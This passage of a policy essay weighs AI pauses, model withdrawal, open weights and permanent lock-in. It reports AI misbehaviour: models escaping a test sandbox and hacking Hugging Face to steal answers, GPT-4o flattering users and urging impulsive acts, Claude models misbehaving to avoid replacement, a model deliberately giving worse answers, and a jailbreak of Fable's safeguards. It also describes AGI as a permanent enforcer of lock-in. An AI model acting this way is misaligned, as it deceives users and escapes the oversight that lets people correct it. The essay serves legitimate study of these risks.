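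The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since politicians and AI companies may take it as advice. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, although he cites no survey. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Häggström therefore wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

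When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's choices doesn't take the decision away from her, and that we can likewise study the consequences of a launch date without settling who should choose it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the people in the model don't all want the same date. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so some of them would have to run a risk for the benefit of others.

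Counting future generations makes the delay much longer. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make those generations more likely to exist. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay then rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent, and people would still live another 1,008 years on average.

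We can also adapt Bostrom's formula for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The risk of waiting is then the yearly chance that something else causes extinction, instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and a successful launch would remove it, the best delay in the same case is 29 years. If it is 1 in 100, the best delay is 8 years. A longer delay can therefore be right for humanity even though most people alive today would prefer a shorter one, because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct.

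Bostrom himself made the classic argument for such patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which held that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes giving extinction this special weight in decisions about AI. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, some readers argued that people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Others replied that his reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on any slim hope of immortality.

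### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways an attempt to bring about a delay could go wrong, even if the delay would be worthwhile in theory. Some of the harm could come from the campaign alone. If people call for a pause and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. The campaign might also turn AI into a partisan issue, or provoke companies into sidelining their own safety researchers. But Bostrom acknowledges that it could also win more money for safety research, even if there is never a pause.

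Developers who observe a pause may lose ground to those who don't. Suppose that, in the two-period example, a less careful rival might irrevocably deploy a version of the technology with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. That outcome is worth minus 12 over the two periods. If the rival does this with probability v while the planner waits, waiting is worth 8 − 20v, and the planner does better to deploy irrevocably if v is above one in five.

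But this assumes that the planner can keep the rival out by deploying first. If the rival would go ahead anyway, hurrying only adds another risky deployment. A company ahead of its rivals can also pause without falling behind if the pause is no longer than its lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a longer pause would need an agreement that covered the rivals too.

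A second worry is that computing power will accumulate during a pause. Suppose companies would otherwise triple the size of their largest training runs each year. If they stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the first run afterwards could be nine times as large as the last one before the pause. People would have had no experience with a model of intermediate size, and better algorithms could make the jump even larger. In an extreme case, ordinary computers might become powerful enough to run dangerous systems before the pause ended, and then no government could control them.

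A regulator could reduce this problem by lifting the limit in steps, so that the first run was only three times as large and developers had to test the result before going further. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. It is harder to stop people from thinking of better algorithms, so this objection is more serious for a long pause than for a short one.

Bostrom also fears that a pause might never end. People may keep putting off a frightening step, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The delay could continue even if nobody was inconsistent, because each new group of leaders, if healthy and not very old, may have good reason to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the delay, but a single dominant power or a strictly enforced global ban would remove that competition. The agreements that best keep rivals from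 catching up are therefore also the hardest to end.

Temporary rules can also last for financial reasons. A government has to pay for an inspectorate before a pause begins, and it can't recover that money by ending the pause. It will correctly ignore this cost when deciding whether to continue, so continuing the pause may be worthwhile even if starting it wasn't. Companies and officials who have adjusted to the rules may also defend them.

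Finally, a government could abuse the powers it needs to enforce a pause. Inspectors looking for secret training runs might collect information that helps the government spy on its opponents. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into military laboratories, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Bostrom worries that strict global enforcement could eventually lead towards totalitarian rule.

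How intrusive inspectors must be depends on what they are looking for. Training the largest models requires large data centres, so inspectors could watch a limited number of sites and leave private computers alone. A law could also keep the inspectorate separate from the police and from any government AI project. These protections would become less effective if dangerous training no longer needed large data centres. Leaving AI unregulated also has political risks, because a company or government that got far ahead might gain power that nobody else could check.

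### Making the policy itself reversible

Governments can make a restraint easier to reverse by deciding in advance how it will end. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. Kolstad's work on climate policy offers some support for temporary measures, since his results suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one when he allowed for learning.

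A sunset clause doesn't guarantee that a law will end. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made fourteen of them permanent. Its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which had a ten-year limit, did lapse in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it.

The opposite danger is that a pause will expire too soon. Suppose that without a sunset clause, a pause in the two-period example has a 30 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Waiting is then worth 5.6. A sunset clause might reduce that chance to 5 per cent but add a probability s that the pause lapses before researchers have their answer. If it does, deployment goes ahead without the information and is worth 2. Waiting with the clause is therefore worth 7.6 − 6s, so the clause is an improvement only if s is below one third.

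A deadlocked legislature could let a restraint lapse without anyone deciding that the technology was safe. Such a lapse matters most if the next step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. A known expiry date also lets companies stockpile chips and prepare to resume at full speed.

Scheduled reviews are an alternative. The restraint continues, but at fixed intervals an independent body has to publish the latest evidence, and the government has to give reasons for keeping, relaxing or ending the restraint. This makes an accidental lapse less likely, but a government could approve one extension after another without much thought. A law might combine the two methods by requiring a review every year and expiring after three years, with the first review early enough for the legislature to act on it.

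The default should depend on which mistake would be easier to correct. If a pause on training lapses by accident, a government may be able to impose it again before the next large run finishes. But if a ban on releasing a dangerous model's weights lapses for even a day, a new ban can't recover any copies released in that time. A legislature could therefore let the pause expire automatically and keep the ban in force until someone deliberately lifted it.

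## Which steps in AI can be undone

A pause on training and a ban on publishing weights apply to different steps in the spread of AI, and some steps are much easier to undo than others. A developer trains a model and usually uses it internally first. The developer may then offer the model as a hosted service, and may also publish its weights or training method. Meanwhile, companies and public bodies reorganise their work around the models they use.

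The table ranks these steps from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough.

| Step | What can come back | Who can bring it back | At what cost | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training a model | The situation before the model existed, except for what the staff learned | The developer | The money spent on training | Minutes to stop or delete |
| 2. Running it inside a company | Work without the model; its past actions and output remain | The developer | Lost work and any clean-up | Minutes to switch off, but perhaps days to notice a problem |
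| 3. Offering it as a hosted service | An earlier version, or no service; past conversations remain | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Lost revenue and disruption to customers | Hours to days |
| 4. Building institutions and infrastructure around it | Older ways of working, in part | Each organisation for itself | Rehiring, retraining and rebuilding | Months to years |
| 5. Publishing the method | Nothing, though many readers will lack the means to use it | Nobody | No price would be enough | Never |
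| 6. Publishing the weights | Nothing, for copies already made | Nobody | No price would be enough | Never |

Institutions rank ahead of publication because an organisation can go back to working without AI if it tries hard enough, but nobody can collect every copy of a published file. The order of the last two rows is less clear. People can use published weights at once, but they need enough chips to apply a method. Over many years, though, a method might matter more than any one set of weights, because people can use it to build better models.

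### Training a model and using it internally

Until a model leaves the developer's computers, the developer can delete it. But deletion is hard to reverse too. Training the model again would cost about as much as the first run and, because training normally involves some randomness, would produce a similar model instead of the same one. A developer that is unsure about a model can switch it off and store the weights securely, so that it can still either delete the model or use it later.

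In 2026, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased research model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access to it. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the model and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol had broken out of an isolated test environment during a test of their hacking skills. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

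Locking the model away didn't undo the break-in. Hugging Face had already detected and contained it days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. A company can switch off an internal model within minutes, but it first has to know that it has a reason to.

Internal use has lasting effects even when nothing goes wrong. As Nolan also reports, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If Anthropic stopped using Claude, that code would remain, and its engineers would have to maintain programs that none of them had written. If a model had helped design its successor, switching off the older model would leave the newer one running.

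### Rolling back an update

A developer that hosts a model can replace it for every user at once. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It did this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable, which was still less time than it had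 taken to notice the problem.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went by the users' ratings. A larger trial might not have helped, since people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

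The rollback restored the service but could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Someone who had quit a job with its encouragement would still have had to find another one. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Removing a model and bringing it back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many customers objected. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some had treated the older models as therapists or friends. OpenAI restored GPT-4o a day later, but only for paying subscribers, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (Business Today, 2025). VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

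The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a percentage of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among the paying subscribers who could choose it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users started building their own versions.

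OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-4o as still available through the API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model, so programmers could keep using it after ordinary subscribers had lost it. OpenAI made each of these decisions alone. Its customers could complain, which worked in August, but they had no copy of the model themselves.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

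OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within a day because it still had the weights. A company that deletes a model's weights makes its retirement permanent. Storing weights is cheap, and the main expense is keeping chips ready to run a model for the public. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it offers, so it continues to retire old ones.

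In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons to regret retiring a model. Some users prefer a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models also misbehaved to avoid being replaced. Most speculatively, Anthropic added, models might have interests of their own.

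Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The policy preserves quasi-option value at low cost. Nobody knows yet what researchers will want from old models or whether model welfare will turn out to matter, and deleting the models would make it impossible to act on the answers. But the policy preserves only the ability to bring a model back. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* expresses a hope of making past models publicly available again "at some point", and until then customers have to move their software to a newer model. The promise to keep the old models would also lapse if the company failed.

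Keeping a model's weights is less attractive if the model is dangerous, because someone might steal them. That risk hardly matters for a model that Anthropic retired only to make room for a better one. A company that withdrew a model because it could help people make weapons would have to weigh the value of studying it later against the risk of theft, and might reasonably delete it.

### When a government orders the withdrawal

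In June 2026, a government forced a developer to withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

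The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A log published by the programmer Willison (2026) shows API access ending at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and get it to find weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same, and that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent procedure set out in law.

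On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted eighteen days. Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the interval as time spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

The restored service was slightly different from the one customers had lost. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable now refused basic questions about biology.

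During the suspension, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the error message in Willison's log pointed them to Opus 4.8. One day after the cut-off, the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology.

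It is harder to say how many customers Anthropic lost for good. The payments company Ramp analysed spending by 70,000 American businesses and found that Fable's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools had stopped rising at 11 per cent. But 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian news report on these figures, attributes the plateau mainly to Fable's price, so the suspension may have had little to do with it.

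### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could impose the new classifier on all its customers because their requests passed through a service it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

Even the largest models are easy to copy and keep. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, so a copy fits on a single hard drive. Users also retrain and compress the models they download, and a search for files identical to the original would miss these versions.

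Few people own enough chips to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 at a useful speed. But many companies rent out chips by the hour, so a government that wanted to stop people from using a particular model would have to get all of these companies to check what their customers were running.

### How long withholding a model keeps the choice open

A developer that withholds its weights keeps a choice open only until somebody else publishes a model with the same abilities, which can happen soon. In 2025, OpenAI found that existing open models came close to its own new ones on most biological tests. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three sets of programming tasks that take several hours each. But benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities, and Shen still thought the top American models had a significant technological lead.

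While Fable was suspended, Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Anthropic, every model could write the same code to exploit the weakness. If so, suspending Fable did nothing to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the test covered only one fairly easy task. The company also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses more effectively than any other model. An open model might therefore match a closed one immediately on routine hacking, but only much later on the most difficult kind.

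Even a short delay can be useful if people can use the time. Anthropic's restricted release of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 let companies that maintain critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their software. Those repairs will still protect them after other developers build comparable models.

A delay is less useful if it ends before anybody has learned anything. Suppose researchers need a year to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and another company will publish an equally capable model in six months. The first developer can withhold its weights for the whole year, but the choice of whether to make such a model public will be gone after six months unless the other company also waits.

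Hosting a model can shorten the delay, because a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate it, which is called distillation. American officials worried that foreign groups might copy Mythos this way, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Anthropic can close a suspicious account, but it can't retrieve the answers the account has already received.

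### How openness keeps other options open

Customers can benefit when nobody can recall a model. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian company Indusface, told Business Standard that open-weight models "cannot be revoked by anyone's directive" if you run them yourself. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open models, even if these took more effort to deploy. The people who protested the loss of GPT-4o could have kept using it if they had held its weights.

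Publishing a model therefore lets its users keep it permanently, but removes society's option to withdraw it. Society can't fully preserve both options, because users can be certain of keeping a model only if nobody can take it from them.

Which option is worth more depends on the model. Most businesses want a dependable tool for ordinary work such as drafting and programming, and a model somewhat behind the frontier is often good enough. The most serious dangers come from the most capable models. A developer could host its strongest model and publish weaker ones after testing them, which would give customers a fallback without making the greatest risks permanent. This compromise would stop working once even the weaker models were too dangerous to publish.

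Open weights also provide less independence than they seem to. A business that runs GLM-5.2 itself still relies on Zhipu for the next version and on chipmakers for the hardware. If Zhipu stopped publishing its models, the business could keep using its current version but would fall behind.

### Publishing the method

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google couldn't keep it to itself after that, and OpenAI and other rivals built their businesses on it.

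Training a large model with a published method still requires data, engineers and many chips, so a government might be able to limit the method's use by controlling the chips. Withholding a method may only delay its spread, since other researchers can discover it independently.

People can learn methods from a model as well as from a paper. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable, it had the model deliberately give worse answers to questions about building powerful AI systems, which proved controversial. Anthropic can lift such a restriction at any time. If it had allowed full answers at first and restricted them later, it couldn't have made people forget what they had read.

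### Building work around AI

Many organisations are now building AI into their operations. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products based on it for banks, healthcare and the public sector. Dependence can also grow while the developer pays little attention. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less of a year earlier.

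Some customers were poorly prepared for the loss of Fable. Tandon said that teams "lost access overnight, with no warning and no recourse", though he gave no figures. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have reorganised around it. Opus 4.8 was also an alternative for those that could make do with it. Customers would have found it much harder to cope with an order that covered all of a company's models, or that came after several years of use.

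Tandon recommends that businesses treat models as interchangeable parts, which helps if they lose a supplier but not if they have to work without AI. Suppose an insurer that used to employ twenty people to assess claims now employs five to check an AI model's decisions. If the supplier withdraws the model, the insurer can switch to another supplier. But if the insurer discovers that all the available models make the same serious mistake, its five assessors can handle only a quarter of the claims, and fewer if they are out of practice.

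The insurer could keep ten assessors and have them regularly settle claims by hand. It would then pay five extra salaries for an option it might never use, while its competitors saved the money. Entrenchment also makes the option more expensive over time, as experienced assessors retire and the insurer redesigns its forms and computer systems for the model.

Countries face the same choice on a larger scale. The Indian government is paying for computing capacity at home and supporting Indian models, and Tandon thinks the suspension made this more urgent. If the programme succeeds, a foreign government will find it harder to cut India off. But India will also have data centres to pay for and an industry that depends on them, which will make it harder for India to use less AI.

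## Permanent lock-in and the case for postponing final choices

An insurer that has rebuilt its work around AI could return to human assessors with enough money and time. Philosophers who write about the long-term future worry more about changes that nobody could ever reverse. Suppose a bad law does 10 units of harm per century. The harm comes to 20 units if a later generation repeals the law after two centuries, but 100,000 if it stays in force for a million years, so even a 1 per cent chance of it lasting that long adds 1,000 units of expected harm.

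This arithmetic matters only if something we do now could still have effects in a million years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by philosopher William MacAskill, responds to the common objection that such effects "wash out" over time. People who make this objection usually treat human extinction as an exception, but MacAskill thinks it is less exceptional than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly one half, there would be a one-in-four chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and its value would depend on whose civilisation was better. MacAskill argues that anyone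 willing to make that comparison should also be willing to compare different futures run by humans.

### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society has become very hard or impossible to change for a long time. Writers disagree about its precise definition. *what is lock in* collects several definitions, including one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, who count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel has described a more specific case, in which an AGI whose values never change makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world.

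*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a particular moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can still change in other ways. MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China becoming dominant after the invention of superintelligence. Either country's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still affect the distant future.

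MacAskill prefers this definition partly because it covers rulers who could change their policies but never will. The definition has no sharp boundary, since people can disagree about how much uncertainty is notable.

We also need to know what has become fixed. A dynasty might hold power for centuries while repeatedly changing its policies, or a parliament might survive while its members' values change completely. MacAskill is mainly concerned with values, including any rules about how people may revise them, because values determine what rulers do with their power.

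Lock-in leaves people (or other beings) living under arrangements, whether good or terrible, that they can't change. Ordinary persistence is weaker. Path dependence has kept the QWERTY keyboard in use for about 150 years, but a government that cared enough could still replace it. Lock-in also differs from extinction, which is permanent but leaves no humans behind.

### How AI could preserve a set of goals

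Rulers have always struggled to control the distant future. They die, their heirs disagree with them, soldiers disobey orders, rivals invade, and new inventions upset old plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these obstacles.

MacAskill summarises their argument by imagining a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. The AI systems and robots that serve as its soldiers and police are made to obey the constitution and consult this AGI in disputes, so enforcement no longer depends on recruiting loyal humans. The power stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working systems' goals have drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the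 Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

Keeping several copies makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming corrupted. A single copy would last about a century on average. If the guardians keep five copies, compare them every year and replace any that differ from the majority, they will lose the original only if at least three fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per year.

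But a design flaw or a deliberate attack could affect all five copies at once. Comparing copies also can't reveal a mistake in the original, so the guardians might preserve a badly written constitution. And the scheme requires developers to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and confirm that they have succeeded. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and in 2026 OpenAI couldn't even keep two of its models inside a test environment.

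Some of MacAskill's other mechanisms for lock-in don't need an AGI guardian. If medicine or computer copies of minds made rulers immortal, death would no longer remove them and allow change. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A ruler might also design the next generation to support the regime, which would then have little need for surveillance. Even in a free society, parents and companies that could choose the values of new people and AI systems might pass on the moral errors of their time. People could also alter their own minds, for instance by making their faith in a religion or political party unshakeable.

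Property could also cause lock-in. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first may keep them for as long as they like. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The first claims could therefore come soon after an industrial explosion driven by AGI.

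### From ten years to forever

A government could secure permanent rule in stages, even if it lacks the means to rule forever when it takes power. MacAskill describes one that can expect to stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

Whether a government can hold power permanently depends on how its risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10 per cent at every stage, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. So short-term control can become permanent only if rulers get better at holding power faster than new dangers appear.

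MacAskill expects society to settle into a lasting order, because AI advisers would help rulers avoid mistakes and inventions would stop disrupting society once people had discovered nearly everything. He admits that history has been in constant flux, but points out that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that flux can end, but not that it will, because we know that friction slows the ball and have much less idea what would happen in a society run by superintelligent machines. Rivals might use the same technology to overthrow the rulers, or the rulers might fall out with each other before they had secured their power.

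MacAskill isn't confident either. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by only about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Losing control without deciding to

In all these cases, somebody makes a choice that turns out to be final. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without anyone making such a choice and without any AI system plotting to take over.

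The researchers begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think it matters more that these systems have always needed human workers. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70 per cent. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

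If AI systems did most of the work, these pressures would weaken. Each step toward that point might be reasonable for whoever took it. A company might replace its managers with AI because a competitor has done so, and a government might automate its tax office to save money. Remedies in one area can also create problems in another. For example, if the government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing them.

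Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure food, land or energy. In either case, people might be unable to recover. Each change would look reversible, but people would gradually lose the means to reverse them all. Any one company could rehire its managers, but it would then lose business to companies that hadn't. Protests and strikes would achieve less once the police were automated and nobody needed the strikers' labour.

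*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, questions whether everyone would lose power, since humans would still own the machines. Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of capital. If AI takes over all the work and people own the AI, the owners get all 100, so humanity's share hasn't changed. People who own nothing would lose their income, and the result would be extreme inequality, with a small group of people still in charge. That group would have strong reasons to keep control, and if their AI advisers were truthful, they would get plenty of warning before losing it.

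According to the notes, everyone could lose power if AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they didn't reliably pursue what people wanted, but this is a more familiar danger. The estimate in the notes is that if developers had solved this problem, the disempowerment of all humans would be roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a guess, and for somebody with no capital it may make little difference whether machines or a few dozen billionaires hold power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats such a concentration as a danger in itself and considers an unlikely but extreme case in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

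Owning capital may not be enough to keep control, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and deal with it as it emerged. Kulveit and colleagues expect the usual ways of correcting course to fail. As with Collingridge's dilemma, the outcome depends on whether people recognise the problem while they can still do something about it. The researchers therefore suggest tracking signs such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of legislation. A government could use such figures to decide in advance when to intervene.

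Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will resist much earlier. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

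This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats people as passive, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that AI-equipped security forces would make it less effective. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A social conflict over AI could end badly, and he includes lock-in among the processes that might shape its outcome.

### The argument for a long reflection

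If some choices could last forever, perhaps we should put them off until we understand them better. *what is existential security* sets out the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 proposal that humanity should proceed in three stages. First, we reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. Then comes what Ord calls the Long Reflection, when we would "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). We try to achieve our full potential only after that.

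Ord suggested that the long reflection might take centuries or more. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes MacAskill imagining perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere he has mentioned a million years.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. People may soon make choices that nobody can later undo.
2. People who decided later would know more or reason better.
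3. It is feasible to postpone these choices.
4. The costs of postponing them are bearable.

This argument applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to all of humanity over a very long time. Someone can accept it for some choices and not others, because its premises may hold, for example, for claims to other star systems but not for the use of AI in government.

The case for expecting such choices soon rests mostly on forecasts of AGI. In August 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasters who put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. But permanent control requires more than AGI. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, then an even chance at each of three further steps: one country or alliance becomes dominant, it tries to make its control permanent, and it succeeds. The chance of lock-in by this route is 10 per cent.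 These numbers are only illustrative, and there are other routes, but a 10 per cent chance of something permanent would be enough to take the premise seriously.

The argument applies less easily to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no final choice to postpone. Nobody would think of automating one more tax office as deciding humanity's future. To prevent this kind of lock-in, people would have to limit the ordinary use of AI, which would mean giving up far more than they would by postponing a few momentous decisions.

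### Would later deciders choose better?

Moral progress is the main reason to postpone final choices. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) notes that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries while political equality has grown. He adds that we still treat billions of animals in the meat industry unjustly. If people in 1700 had fixed their values forever, they would have fixed many that we now find appalling, and our descendants may think the same of ours.

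Progress of this kind isn't guaranteed. Suppose the best permanent arrangement we could choose today is worth 60 out of 100. Later deciders would choose one worth 90 if they were wiser than us, and one worth 20 if they were worse. Postponing is then better on average only if they have more than about a 57 per cent chance of being wiser.

Our early choices may affect that chance. If we design our successors to share our opinions, or let a dictator who never hears criticism decide what they learn, they may think for thousands of years and still reach the conclusions somebody planned for them. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the proposal seems to treat lack of time as the main problem, when people may not be safe enough to oversee powerful AI, however long they think. A group that reasons badly could become more certain of its errors. Postponement is more promising if people use the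 time to improve how they argue, for example by protecting critics and testing ideas on a small scale.

It is also unclear who would judge whether later values were better. If our descendants decided that individual freedom didn't matter, they would call it progress, but most of us would call it a disaster. Ord's argument works best for people who would trust a conclusion because of how others reached it, even if they would reject it today.

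### Who would enforce the delay?

Postponement fails if one country goes ahead while the others reflect. To continue the example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that later deciders will be wiser, so that postponing is worth 76 if the delay holds. If there is also a probability b that the delay breaks down and the most ruthless group imposes an outcome worth 10, the value of postponing falls to 76 − 66b. Deciding now is then better if b is above 24 per cent.

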